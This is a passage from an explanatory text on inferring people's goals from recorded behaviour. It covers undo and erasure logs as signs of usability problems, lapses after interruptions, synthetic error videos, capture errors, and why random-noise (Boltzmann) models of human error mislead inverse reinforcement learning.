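A plug-in recorded the time of every undo and erasure. Akers (2009) explains in *Backtracking Events as Indicators of Software Usability Problems* that SketchUp does not notify plug-ins of erasures, so the plug-in inferred one whenever part of the model disappeared while the eraser was the selected tool. Participants could also click "Report an Issue" when they ran into trouble, which only added a line to the log.

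Afterwards, the computer cut a 20-second clip from the screen recording around each event and merged clips that overlapped. Participants watched their own clips and explained what they had been thinking and doing, whether the program had surprised them, and how they had got around the difficulty. If they had undone or erased something without reporting a problem, they also said why.

They gave these explanations to another participant, who could ask questions until the answers were clear. The researchers had tried simpler arrangements first. Akers, Jeffries and colleagues (2012), in *Backtracking Events as Indicators of Usability Problems in Creation-Oriented Applications*, describe a separate pilot with 54 people, in which two SketchUp designers watched the clips without commentary. The designers knew what each person was trying to build, but in nearly half of the clips they suspected a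 problem they couldn't identify. A learner with only a screen recording is worse off than these designers because it doesn't know the person's goal.

### What the undos and erasures revealed

The 35 participants produced 139 undo clips, or about one for every four minutes of modelling, along with 113 erase clips and 101 clips of problems they had reported. The researchers discarded 29 clips they could not interpret, and one researcher identified 95 distinct usability problems from the rest. Based on ratings by three people who knew SketchUp well, 25 of these problems were severe.

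| | Undo | Erase | Undo and erase combined | Users' own reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips analysed | 129 | 103 | 232 | 92 |
| Clips with no problem (false alarms) | 0 | 63 | 63 (27%) | 1 (1%) |
| Problems revealed, out of 95 | 65 | 38 | 74 (78%) | 65 (68%) |
| Severe problems revealed, out of 25 | 20 | 19 | 23 (92%) | 22 (88%) |

Undo and erase together revealed 92% of the severe problems, slightly more than the users reported. That is a share of the 25 severe problems that at least one of the methods found, not the chance that someone who goes wrong will press undo. A single clip from one person was enough to count a problem as found, even if other people had the same trouble and undid nothing. Of the 215 individual difficulties the researcher identified, 35 were incidental, such as a second problem that happened to occur in the same clip as an undo.

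The false alarms are more useful to a learner. All 63 in the combined column came from erasures. Some people were erasing surplus edges that SketchUp had drawn automatically. Others had drawn temporary lines to align parts of the model, then erased the lines. They could not have used undo, because it would also have reversed the alignment. Drawing a guide line and then erasing it is a good technique, and a learner that dismissed both steps as a corrected error would fail to learn it.

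None of the 129 undo clips was a false alarm. Even if the clips were independent, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. When Akers and colleagues repeated the experiment with 24 people retouching photographs in Adobe Photoshop, 5 of 102 undo clips (4.9%) were false alarms. Akers reports 12% for the same experiment because he also counts two commands that partly restore an earlier version of the image.

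The SketchUp users gave 52 explanations for not reporting a problem that had led them to undo or erase something. In 30 cases they blamed themselves, although the researchers had repeatedly told them to disregard who was at fault. In 16 cases they thought the problem was too minor, and in 6 they forgot. People probably blame themselves most readily for slips, so a log of undos may record many slips that users would not report.

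### Difficulties with the program and errors by the user

The researchers were looking for faults in the software, but a learner needs to know what the person meant to do. One of the five false alarms in Photoshop was still a real slip, made by a participant who rushed the work after being told to stop. Conversely, some of the genuine problems involved no slip. People who couldn't find the brightness control deliberately tried one unsuitable command after another, including "extrude" and "solarize", to see what each would do.

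The low false-alarm rates therefore show that undo nearly always accompanied some difficulty, but not that it nearly always corrected a slip. The invoice calculation depended on how often people undo actions that were not slips, which these rates do not measure.

Akers judged that most of the problems in his experiments were mistakes. He also asked three people to sort the SketchUp problems by the stage at which they arose: planning, turning the plan into a specific action, physically carrying out the action, or judging the result. Most slips of the hand would fall under physical action. The three raters agreed poorly, even after two half-hour training sessions. An expert on the scheme told Akers it was meant to be used while the participant was still in the laboratory and could answer questions. A learner that labels errors from a log alone would probably do no better than the raters.

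### Five reasons to undo

Akers lists six purposes of undo and similar commands, including recovering from errors of any kind. For a learner, it makes sense to split those errors into slips and mistakes, and to set aside two other purposes: reversing things the software did by itself and removing temporary aids such as the guide lines. The table shows what the experiments found for the remaining purposes.

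| Reason | What happened in the experiments | Can the data identify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A SketchUp user chose "Cut" instead of "Copy" and noticed when the object vanished | In clear cases, with the user's explanation |
| Mistake found from its result | A user tried to resize a rectangle with a tool that distorted it, then reversed the change and drew a new one | In clear cases, with the user's explanation |
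| Trying out an option | Two Photoshop false alarms came from people experimenting to learn the program | Partly, because many other trials counted as usability problems |
| Change of mind about the design | No examples | No, because the goals were fixed |
| Inspecting an earlier state | Nobody switched back and forth with undo and redo | No, because there were no examples to compare |

The lack of examples in the last two rows is weak evidence about how people work when they are free to choose. Akers proposes that people undo to explore designs only when their goal is loosely specified, and that they make mistakes mostly when they have to work out the method themselves. Slips can happen in any task. He had not tested this theory, but it gives a good reason not to apply the SketchUp figures to someone designing a poster. A clerk following a fixed procedure is a closer match, though the clerk's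 method is fixed as well as the goal.

Inspection should be the easiest reason to recognise, because someone who goes back only to look will normally press redo afterwards. Akers cites a study in which Heer and others found that users of a data exploration program used undo 12 times as often as redo. They inferred that people used undo more to recover from errors than to revisit earlier charts. The ratio suggests that people seldom go back just to look, but it is weaker evidence about how often people try out options, since someone who tries an option and dislikes it has no reason to press redo.

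### How soon, how far back and what comes next

A log with no explanations still records how long the person waited before undoing, how many steps they undid and what they did next. It is reasonable to infer a slip if someone immediately undoes one step and repeats the command on a neighbouring target, as the clerk did with "Delete" and "Save attachment". If someone undoes a long run of steps and then tries a different approach, they have more likely found a mistake in their plan. The experiments were not designed to test either rule. Individual cases from the experiments can show where the rules would fail, but not how often.

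The delay before an undo depends on how quickly the result becomes visible, as well as on the kind of error. Many SketchUp users erased an edge that they took for a decorative line, and the surfaces attached to it vanished. Some who were building a curved bridge undid the erasure and left the line where it was. They reversed a single step, presumably soon after seeing the damage, but their error was a mistake rather than a slip, because they had erased the edge they meant to erase. Their next action is better evidence of this than the delay, because after a slip they would have erased a different edge. Instead, they stopped trying to erase anything there.

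Other mistakes stayed hidden much longer. The problem rated most severe was that people believed two parts of a model were lined up when they were not. Some found out only when they turned the model to view it from another side. The delay in such cases depends mainly on when the person happens to look.

The number of steps undone is also ambiguous, because undo in both programs normally works backwards from the latest step. Someone who performs steps A, B, C, D and E and then notices that A was wrong has to undo all five. If they then perform X, B, C, D and E, only A needed replacing, and it could have been a slip. If they perform P, Q and R instead, they have probably abandoned the whole approach. A learner should therefore compare the steps before and after the undo, because the number undone mostly shows how late the person noticed the error.

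Several short undos can also be part of one search for the right settings. A Photoshop user applied a brightening tool to the same part of a picture eight or ten times, undoing each attempt and changing the brush size or another setting. This would look like a series of slips in a log that recorded only command names. The changes of setting show that the user was trying out options, so the log needs to include them.

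Undo sometimes removes a step the person wanted to keep. Many SketchUp users pressed undo to cancel an unfinished action, and the program also reversed the finished step before it. Those who noticed often repeated the lost step, but others carried on without realising it was gone. A learner that deletes every undone step from a recording would then delete a step that belongs in the procedure. If the same step soon reappears unchanged, the person probably never meant to remove it. If it doesn't reappear, the log may contain no sign that anything is wrong.

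People also correct slips without a successful undo. One Photoshop user chose "Fit to Screen" instead of "Actual Pixels", the item next to it in the menu. The neighbouring-target rule should catch this kind of slip, but undo did not work on that command, so the user spent about 20 seconds rearranging the windows by hand. Some SketchUp users who deleted the wrong edge simply drew it again. To find such corrections, a learner would have to check whether the person had restored an earlier state, whatever commands they used.

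Some mistakes don't lead to an undo or erase. In a later Photoshop experiment, Akers compared clips of undos with conventional tests, in which a moderator sat beside each participant. He sorted the problems informally and found difficulties in forming a strategy only in the conventional tests. He explains that people who don't know how to approach a task tend to browse the menus or do nothing for a while. One SketchUp user got an object to the right size by scaling it, measuring it and scaling it again, but knew there must be a better way. A learner that treated undo as its only sign of trouble would copy this method as if the user had recommended it.

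Researchers could test these rules with the same procedure of logging, clips and interviews. They would need to ask people whether they had clicked what they meant to, then compare the answers with the delay, the number of steps undone and the next action.

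## Steps left out: lapses in procedures and instruction videos

Unlike an undo, a forgotten step leaves no entry in the log, so a learner may take the step to be optional, and some programs would do so after a single lapse. *VidParse* (Gupta, Kambhamettu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows a person through a kitchen task using video from a wearable camera. The system first builds a task graph, a map of which steps can follow which, from example recordings. It marks a step as optional if some valid examples leave it out.

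This rule is safe if somebody has checked that the examples contain no errors. Suppose nobody has, and people forget a required step 3% of the time, as in the earlier example of the tick. The chance that at least one of 20 recordings lacks the step is $1 - 0.97^{20}$, or 46%. With 100 recordings it is 95%. More recordings therefore make the rule less reliable, unless the learner also considers how often the step is missing.

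### Forgetting what comes after the goal

People forget some steps much more often than others. They tend to forget a step that remains after they have what they came for, such as taking their card out of a cash machine or the original out of a photocopier. Psychologists call this a post-completion error.

*The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors* (Li, Blandford and colleagues, 2008) describes a computer game that Michael Byrne and Susan Bovair used in 1997 to study postcompletion errors. People make these errors when they forget a step that remains after they have achieved their main goal. Players destroyed enemy ships by following a fixed procedure. They had to switch on a component called the Tracker to fire, and switch it off after destroying the ship. In an experiment with no extra demands on memory, players forgot to switch it off on 13 of 140 occasions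 (9.3%).

In another experiment, Byrne and Bovair made some players recall letters while they played. They also measured each player's working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time. Players with a high capacity and no letters to recall forgot the Tracker about 15% of the time, compared with about 75% for players with a low capacity who had to recall letters. Byrne and Bovair proposed that reaching the main goal tends to push the remaining step out of an overloaded memory.

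In later experiments with the same game, a reminder that appeared just before the final step eliminated the error, while a fixed one that appeared earlier made no reliable difference. A learner should therefore check what was on the screen when the person left out the step. If a prompt had just appeared, the person is less likely to have forgotten the step and may have skipped it on purpose.

Li and colleagues ran an experiment with a simulated doughnut machine, where the final step was clicking a button to clean it. On some trials, 75 seconds of mental arithmetic interrupted the work. The 31 students in the analysis forgot to clean the machine on 29.8% of trials when the arithmetic came just before that step, 8.9% when it came earlier and 8.6% when there was no interruption. Li and colleagues explain this by assuming that each step in a routine reminds people of the next, and that an interruption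 breaks this link.

But the step that students forgot most often came near the start. They had to select each compartment of the machine before entering any settings, and they failed to select the first one on about 34% of trials. Li and colleagues had not expected this. Interruptions didn't make students more likely to forget to select the later compartments either, perhaps because people remember steps imposed by a device differently from other steps. Like cleaning the machine, selecting a compartment does nothing to the doughnuts. The clerk's tick is similar, since it neither files the invoice nor records the amount.

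Two other students left out the cleaning on every trial. Li and colleagues excluded them because they had probably never learned the step, which would make their error a mistake rather than a lapse. People who know a step usually forget it only some of the time, but a learner with only one recording from each person can't tell a lapse from a mistake.

In a second experiment, 34 people had to clean the machine only when a message at the start of the trial told them to. They forgot on 27% of the trials that required cleaning and cleaned needlessly on 11% of the others. A learner watching recordings of these trials would see only that people cleaned more often after the message, and would have to work out that the message made cleaning compulsory.

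### Losing one's place

Much shorter interruptions also cause lapses. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) had 300 students repeat a cycle of seven steps in the order of the letters in UNRAVEL. At each step, the student made a choice about characters on the screen. For U, the student pressed one key if a character was underlined and another if it was in italics. The choice for R was between red and yellow. Every step had its own two keys, so each keypress showed which step the student thought came next.

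About every six steps, the students had to stop and type a few characters into a box.

| Interruption | Average length | Wrong step immediately afterwards | Wrong step later on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing four characters | 4.4 seconds | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| Typing two characters | 2.8 seconds | 4.3% | 2.0% |

The shorter interruption lasted about as long as one step of the task, so the delay alone can't explain why students lost their place. Altmann and colleagues suggest that the current step reminds students of the next one, and that turning to something else cuts off this reminder.

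Apart from causing these lapses, the interruptions had little effect. When students chose the right step, they were no more likely than usual to press the wrong one of its two keys. Correct responses were only slightly slower straight after the longer interruption, averaging 3.04 seconds compared with 2.73 seconds later on, and the shorter interruption caused no measurable delay. A learner therefore can't rely on slow or careless work to detect a recent interruption.

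A person who loses their place may repeat a step instead of skipping one. Immediately after an interruption, students were more likely to repeat the step they had just done than to skip one, although the difference was reliable only for the longer interruption. At other times, skipping one step was more common. If a demonstrator repeats a step after an interruption, the learner should suspect a lapse before concluding that the procedure requires the step twice.

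*Human Error as an Emergent Property of Action Selection and Task Place-Holding* describes a simulation that reproduced both the effect of memory load in Byrne and Bovair's game and the effect of interruptions in the UNRAVEL task. In the simulation, memories fade and active memories prompt related ones. The two kinds of lapse could therefore have a common cause, though the simulation doesn't prove that they do.

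### Signs that a step is missing

A learner that knows when people tend to forget can adjust how strongly it treats a missing step as evidence that the step is optional. The earlier calculation assumed that clerks skip an optional tick half the time. If they also forgot a required tick as often as Li and colleagues' students forgot to clean the machine, one recording without the tick would multiply the odds that it is required by 0.086/0.5 = 0.17. If an interruption came just before the tick was due, the factor would be 0.298/0.5 = 0.60. Three uninterrupted recordings with the tick would outweigh the first omission, while one would be enough to outweigh the omission after an interruption.

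The doughnut machine gave students no visual clue to how far they had got, so office clerks may forget steps less often. A step missing right after an interruption should still be weak evidence that the step is optional. To use this, the learner has to be able to detect the interruption. A log will show that the clerk switched to a chat window, but not that a colleague asked a question. The interruption also has to be recent, since Altmann and colleagues found an effect only on the step immediately after it.

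Another sign is a later step that depends on the missing one. *RegulAR* (2026) describes an assistant that uses a graph of such dependencies to distinguish steps that people may do in any order from steps whose prerequisites they have not met. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of VLMs for Zero-shot Procedural Mistake Detection* (2026) gives a similar rule to a model that interprets video and text. The model must treat a step done before its prerequisites differently from a required step that never happens in the video.

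If the later step fails, the person probably forgot something. If it succeeds, the missing step was either unnecessary or was done out of sight. For example, a clerk who types the right amount without opening the invoice has presumably seen the figure somewhere else.

Unfortunately, this sign is least useful where the learner needs it most. People often notice a forgotten step because they can't continue without it, and then they go back and do it. The steps that stay missing are mostly ones that no later step depends on, such as ticking the register, which the clerk can skip and still archive the email.

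The clearest sign of a lapse is that the person goes back to the missing step. If the clerk archives the email, reopens it, ticks the register and archives the email again, the second archiving suggests that the tick should have come first. If the clerk archives the email and then just ticks the register, this may be a late repair, or the order may not matter.

Because people can return, a program that watches someone live can't be sure that a step is missing until the task is over. Feldman, Shimshoni and Dror (2026), in *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video*, therefore wait until the end of the video and subtract the steps they have detected from the list of instructions:

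$$\widehat{O} = \{1,\ldots,K\} \setminus \widehat{S}$$

Here $K$ is the number of instructions, $\widehat{S}$ is the set of steps that the program detected and $\widehat{O}$ is the set it reports as left out. A badly performed step still counts as detected. The program subtracts the detected steps from its list of instructions, so a learner that is watching a demonstration to find out what the instructions are can't use this method.

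Strong expectations about a procedure can also hide a lapse. *ESTANet* (2026) describes a program that detects errors by comparing predictions based on short and long stretches of video. In one example, the person left out a step, but the long-range prediction still included it, while the short-range prediction matched what was on screen. The program treats such disagreements as a sign of error. A learner that relied only on the long-range prediction would have recorded the procedure as complete.

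### Adding errors to recordings

Real lapses are rare and hard to collect, so Loginova and Keller add artificial errors to recordings of people doing everyday tasks correctly (*How to Correctly Make Mistakes*, 2026). Their system, PIE-V, uses five types of error. The examples in the table apply them to the clerk.

| Type | What changes | Example | Psychological explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A required step is missing | The clerk does not tick the register | Memory lapse, especially near the end |
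| Insertion | There is an extra step | The clerk types the amount twice | Unintended repetition, or a step from another routine |
| Substitution | A different step replaces the right one | The clerk forwards the email instead of archiving it | Confusion between similar steps |
| Transposition | Steps are in the wrong order | The clerk archives the email before saving the attachment | Poor sequencing under heavy mental load |
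| Wrong execution | The step is right but a detail is wrong | The clerk saves the attachment in the wrong folder | Slip in carrying out the step |

The types describe the form of an error, and the explanations are only typical causes, so the clerk's choice of "April" counts as wrong execution here even though it was a mistake.

PIE-V divides each procedure into three phases of roughly equal effort, based on the length and complexity of the steps. The probability that an error is a deletion rises from 10% in the first phase to 20% in the second and 25% in the third. But PIE-V also places more errors in the middle phase than in the last, so before other adjustments the two phases should contain about the same number of deletions. This only loosely reproduces Byrne and Bovair's finding, which concerned one particular step after the goal.

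PIE-V then determines whether the person notices each error. The probability of noticing starts at a value that depends on the type of error and the phase. PIE-V multiplies this value by four factors, for how severe the error is, how essential the step is, how noticeable that kind of action is and how much mental load the step involves. The result is kept within fixed limits. If the person notices the error, PIE-V determines whether they act on it and, if so, how and how many steps later. In one example, someone fits a bicycle wheel wrongly, stops and fits it again.

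Language models rewrite the procedure to include the errors and corrections, check that it still makes sense and revise it where necessary. Video generators then produce the altered scenes. Loginova and Keller applied PIE-V to 50 scenarios covering 17 tasks, adding 102 errors and 27 corrections.

That is about one correction for every four errors, but it doesn't measure how often people correct themselves, because Loginova and Keller set the detection rates by hand to fit psychological accounts of error, not from data. A learner that used these rates to interpret an uncorrected action would be relying on their assumptions.

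Five people rated the results, along with 25 videos from each of four existing collections of people making errors. They also rated errors that the language model GPT-5.2 wrote without PIE-V's plan.

| Source of the errors | Judged to be real errors | Human plausibility (1 to 5) | Procedure no longer logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-V with GPT-5.2 | 89% | 3.41 | 6% |
| CaptainCook4D | 74% | 3.71 | 12% |
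| EgoOops | 72% | 3.73 | 28% |
| Assembly101 | 65% | 3.69 | 12% |
| EgoPER | 51% | 2.67 | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 55% | 3.08 | 25% |

PIE-V did best at producing errors that mattered while keeping the rest of the procedure coherent. Its errors seemed less like something a person would do than those in three of the four filmed collections, and many of the filmed errors were staged. The raters agreed closely about what counted as an error but much less about how plausible the errors were. They saw every error highlighted beside a correct version, so we can't tell from their ratings how easily an observer would overlook a missing step.

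The plan did affect lapses. Without it, none of GPT-5.2's 50 errors were deletions, while 31 of the 55 errors from Qwen, another language model, were. Neither mix of errors reliably shows what people forget.

When PIE-V deletes a step, it covers the cut with a short generated clip, often less than three seconds long. A program trained on these videos to recognise lapses could instead learn to detect the clips, which a video of a real lapse would not contain. Loginova and Keller have not yet tested whether training on PIE-V's videos helps a program find errors in real ones.

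## Habits that take over: capture errors and the random-noise model

When someone forgets a step, a familiar routine may take its place, so the recording does not always show a gap. Norman gives the example of driving from his university to the fish shop. The route is almost the same as his route home, which he drives far more often, so his plan for the trip is the home route plus one deviation. If the schema for the deviation is not active enough when he reaches the turning, he misses it and drives home without any fish.

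This is a capture error. A learner following the car would see a smooth drive to a sensible destination. Many learners allow for human error by assuming that people stray from the best action at random, and less often when the consequences would be worse. Neither assumption fits this driver, and a learner that makes them can conclude that the driver didn't want fish.

### When a habit takes over

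One person in Norman's collection, who had recently been playing cards, was counting pages at a photocopier and went from "8, 9, 10" to "Jack, Queen, King". The error came where the two sequences separate, as the driver's did.

Reason calls these errors strong habit intrusions. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, he estimates that they make up about 40% of absent-minded slips. That is a share of slips, so a learner can't use it to estimate how often someone who wants fish will end up at home. The routine that takes over is usually one the person has performed often and recently, and it shares places, movements and objects with the intended one. Distraction matters most at the point where the two routines diverge. If a worry or a nearby event has the person's attention at that moment, they tend to follow the more familiar routine. The risk also rises when a new goal or a change in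 local conditions requires a departure from routine.

Suppose the firm starts asking clerks to forward one supplier's emailed invoices to a manager before archiving them. Clerks who are thinking about something else are likely to archive these invoices immediately, as they always have.

Experience does not protect people from capture errors. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes found 75 accounts of memory failure in a random sample of 1,299 incident reports from pilots, and identified habit capture as one of four themes. They attribute such errors to how memory normally works in well-learned routines, not to a lack of expertise.

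High stakes do not reliably prevent capture errors either. In 1982, a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker. The top deck struck a low railway bridge and six people died. He told the inquest that he had not had in mind that he was driving a double-decker. His remark would also fit a false belief that he was driving a single-decker, but Reason counts the accident as a habit intrusion. Reason argues more generally that circumstances largely determine how serious an error is. The same kind of slip can lead someone to switch on a kettle instead of a toaster or to operate the wrong control in a nuclear power station.

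### Errors as random noise

The standard form of the random-noise model, Boltzmann rationality, gives the probability that a person in situation $s$ takes action $a$:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of the action, the total reward the person can expect after taking it. The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions, so the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the person chooses well. At $\beta = 0$ they choose completely at random, and as $\beta$ grows they come closer to always taking the best action.

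With two options, only the difference in value matters. If $\Delta$ is the value of the fish shop minus the value of going home, the driver goes home with probability

$$P(\text{home}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta\Delta}}$$

When $\beta\Delta$ is 3, this probability is 4.7%. When it is 6, because the driver has guests coming and needs the fish badly, it is 0.25%. The model therefore predicts that errors with worse consequences are rarer. This is partly realistic, since people may pay more attention when a lot is at stake. But the consequences of the Welsh driver's error were so bad that the model would give it almost no chance. A learner that used the model would have to explain the crash by inferring that he didn't much mind hitting the bridge.

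The model also assumes that, once the learner knows the driver's situation and values, errors are independent of each other, so a wrong turning yesterday doesn't change the probability of one today. But if habit caused the error, the driver is likely to repeat it at the same turning.

### The driver who seems to prefer home

The following numbers are invented. A driver sets out for the fish shop on many evenings, and a learner sees only where the car goes. The true value of $\beta\Delta$ is 3, so noise alone would send the driver home on 4.7% of trips. But on a fraction $h$ of trips, habit takes over and the driver goes home regardless of what the fish is worth:

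$$P(\text{home}) = h + (1-h) \times 0.047$$

The learner has no model of habits. It fits the random-noise model by setting $\beta\Delta$ to the value that best explains the trips, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of trips to the shop to trips home.

| Trips on which habit takes over | Trips that end at home | Fitted value of $\beta\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.7% | 3.0 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
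| 30% | 33% | 0.7 |
| 47.5% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 71% | −0.9 |

At 30%, the learner still concludes that the driver prefers the fish shop, but greatly underestimates how much. Above 47.5%, it concludes that the driver prefers home, even though the driver's wishes are the same in every row.

More data makes the learner more certain of an estimate with the wrong sign. If habit takes over on 70% of trips and the learner sees 20 trips in the expected proportions, the 95% confidence interval for $\beta\Delta$ runs from about −1.9 to 0.1, so the learner can't quite rule out a preference for fish. The interval narrows to −1.3 to −0.5 after 100 trips and to −1.1 to −0.8 after 1,000.

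Choosing a different $\beta$ doesn't help. A lower $\beta$ describes a less reliable driver, but even at $\beta = 0$ the car would go to the shop half the time. The model therefore can't predict that a driver who prefers the shop will go home on most trips. If the car usually goes home, the model has to assign home the higher value.

### Errors that persist

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) focuses on the assumption that errors are independent. In its example, a commuter can walk to work by three routes and takes a longer one four days in a row. Because the learner already knows that the commuter wants to get to the office quickly, the random-noise model predicts the shortest route on the fifth day as confidently as on the first.

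Their alternative applies the formula to whole policies instead of single journeys. A policy $\pi$ specifies how the person acts in every situation, and its probability depends on its expected total reward $J(\pi)$:

$$P(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

The person probably has a good policy, but may have one with a consistent flaw. After seeing a few actions, the learner uses Bayes' rule to favour the policies that would have produced them. If the person takes the longer route for four days, the learner predicts that they will probably take it again on the fifth.

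Laidlaw and Dragan tested both models on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens they used, the random-noise model predicted the players' next actions no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as one trained on recordings of other players, even though it started with no data on human play and had to adapt to each player during a game of less than three minutes. In some cases, a player repeatedly took the same poor action in the same situation, and the new model learned to predict it while the random-noise model kept predicting something else.

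This is strong evidence against treating errors as independent, at least in that game. It is less direct evidence about inferring goals, because the players' goal was known throughout. Laidlaw and Dragan expect a better model of behaviour to give better inferences about what people want, but they left that question for later work.

The driver example shows what such a learner might gain. Suppose the learner is comparing a preference for the shop, with $\beta\Delta = 3$, against an equally strong preference for home. Under the random-noise model, each trip home multiplies the odds in favour of home by about 20, so four trips multiply them by about 160,000. Suppose instead that the driver chooses a destination once, with the same probabilities, and then keeps going there, which is a simplified version of choosing a policy. The four trips then reflect a single choice and multiply the odds by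 only about 20. The learner is far less overconfident, but the evidence still favours home. To do better, the learner has to know that the road home is the one the driver knows best.

### Adding habit to the model

A direct repair is to treat behaviour as a mixture of intended and habitual actions:

$$P(a \mid s) = h(s)\,H(a \mid s) + \big(1-h(s)\big)\,\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

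$H(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the practised routine would produce action $a$ in state $s$, and $h(s)$ is the probability that this routine takes over in that state. The learner can estimate $H$ from ordinary days. If the car goes straight home from the university nearly every evening, home is the habitual destination.

The chance of a takeover should depend on the situation. In *A conceptual framework for predicting error in complex human-machine environments*, Freed and Remington describe a simulated operator that makes a capture error when it fails to retrieve a relevant fact from memory and acts on a default assumption that is wrong in that case. They designed the simulation to help interface designers find where such failures are likely. For the driver, $h$ should be high at the turning to the fish shop, especially if nothing there reminds them of fish, and close to zero where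 both routes follow the same road.

The trips alone don't determine $h$. A driver who goes home 71% of the time could prefer the fish shop and have a strong habit, or prefer home and have no habit. The next table shows what a learner would infer from the same trips under different assumptions about habit, when the true rate is 70%.

| Habit rate the learner assumes | Inferred value of $\beta\Delta$ |
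|---|---|
| 0% | −0.9 |
| 20% | −0.6 |
| 40% | −0.1 |
| 50% | 0.3 |
| 60% | 0.9 |
| 70% | 3.0 |

A learner that assumes 50% is far from the true rate but still infers that the driver wants fish. If the learner overestimates the rate at 80%, habit alone should produce more trips home than it saw, so it attributes all of them to habit. The inferred preference for fish then has no upper limit. A learner that could raise $h$ freely could explain away any behaviour, which is a version of the general problem of separating goals from errors.

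Estimating $h$ therefore requires other information. Trips with a known goal can help, like the invoices whose folder nobody disputes. When the driver has arranged to collect a parcel beyond the same turning, the share of trips that end at home gives an estimate of $h$. This estimate may be too low for fish evenings if people concentrate harder when somebody is expecting them.

Distraction provides another test. Suppose the driver goes home on 10% of quiet trips and 65% of trips with a talkative passenger. If the passenger only made the driver's choices noisier, the share of trips home would rise towards 50% but not past it. The rise to 65% suggests either a habit or a real change of plan, such as taking the passenger home.

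Wrong destinations also help distinguish capture errors from random noise. If going to a garden centre and going home are worth the same to the driver, the random-noise model predicts equal numbers of accidental trips to each, whereas a capture error almost always leads to the place the driver usually goes. This test works only if the learner has some independent idea of what the alternatives are worth.

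The driver may turn round at the front door and go back for the fish. This correction is strong evidence that driving home was an error. A driver who stays at home may have made the same error but decided that the shop is now too far away.

### How much damage a wrong model does

In the simulations by Chan and colleagues described earlier, assuming the wrong kind of error impaired learning much more than the biases did when the learner knew about them.

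In one of their examples, a simulated person in a grid can reach a small reward nearby or a larger one further away. The person plans only a few steps ahead, so they never consider the larger reward and head for the small one. A learner that treats errors as random noise infers that the distant reward can't be much better than the nearby one. Like the learner in the driver example, it attributes the choice to the person's values, when the cause is their limited planning.

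The model does not have to be exactly right. As well as testing learners that assumed the wrong strength of bias, Chan and colleagues tested learners that assumed a slightly wrong type of short-sightedness. Some simulated people looked only a fixed number of steps ahead, while the learner assumed they gave rewards less weight the later they came. Other tests reversed this. In both cases, the learner did better than with the random-noise model. Chan and colleagues did not test habit, but the table of assumed habit rates shows the same pattern. Both results support using a rough model of habit rather than none, though neither comes from watching real people.

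In their earlier paper, Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which departures from the random-noise model are harmless. If the learner only needs to find the best behaviour, it will succeed as long as the best action in each situation is also the one the person takes most often. This condition gives the 47.5% threshold in the driver example. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so a driver just below the threshold could still mislead a learner that has seen only a few dozen trips.

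Getting the whole ranking of behaviours right is much harder. Skalse and Abate proved that the random-noise model guarantees this only if its only error is the value of $\beta$. Suppose the driver also runs errands to a bakery, which is worth 2 more than going home, on the scale where the fish shop is worth 3 more. The road to the bakery leaves the university in the opposite direction, so the habit never interferes. With a habit rate of 30% on the fish route, the learner infers 2 for the bakery and 0.7 for the fish shop. It correctly concludes that both errands are worth doing, but if there were time for only one, it would choose the bakery instead of the fish shop, which the driver would have chosen.

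In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that a very small error in the model of a person can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. A wrong $\beta$ is still harmless. But if the learner is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts future rewards, or about how actions change the world, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to resemble the true one.

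When a driver is nearly indifferent, opposite preferences can produce similar behaviour. With $\beta\Delta$ at 0.01, the driver goes to the fish shop on 50.25% of trips, and with $\beta\Delta$ at −0.01, on 49.75%, so a tiny error in predicting the driver's behaviour is enough to reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate's measure counts this as a complete reversal because it ignores the overall size of the rewards, although a driver who hardly cares would lose little from the error. Their results also concern the worst case over a very wide range of possible rewards. They suggest that narrowing the range might avoid some of the problems, which is encouraging for a learner that only has to choose between two filing rules.

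### When the error stays bounded

Hong and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion, but their bound on the error, described earlier, depends on a condition called strong log-concavity.

The driver meets the informal version of this condition, since making the fish more valuable never makes a trip home more likely, but not the formal one. Strong log-concavity requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as the reward parameter increases. As the value of the fish rises, the probability of going home falls quickly at first and then levels off at the habit rate. Its logarithm levels off too, and so curves upwards, as it already does with a habit rate of 30% and $\beta\Delta$ at 3. The error might still be small in a particular case, but the proof does not cover people whose habits take over at the same rate whatever the stakes.

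Skalse and Abate criticise the result on other grounds, objecting to its assumption of a unique reward and its use of the squared distance between reward parameters to measure error. This distance can be large when every reward is doubled, even though the order of preference stays the same. It can also be small between two sets of tiny rewards that give opposite orders.

Hong and colleagues' experiments are the most relevant evidence for the mixture. Ten people played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and treated its behaviour as the true human behaviour. The learner had to infer the pad's position. Its model of the player was a mixture that acted like the imitation program with some probability and like a near-perfect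 player the rest of the time. As the share of human behaviour in the mixture rose, the estimates of the pad's position improved, and small errors in the model did not cause sudden large errors in the estimates.

The learner in this experiment had an unusual advantage, because the human part of its model came from the same behaviour it was trying to interpret. In practice, somebody would first have to collect recordings of people with known goals. The players also struggled mainly because they misunderstood how the spacecraft moved, not because of an old habit. The experiment therefore supports adding realistic errors to the model, but it doesn't show that a learner can discover a habit by itself.

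### Where random noise is good enough

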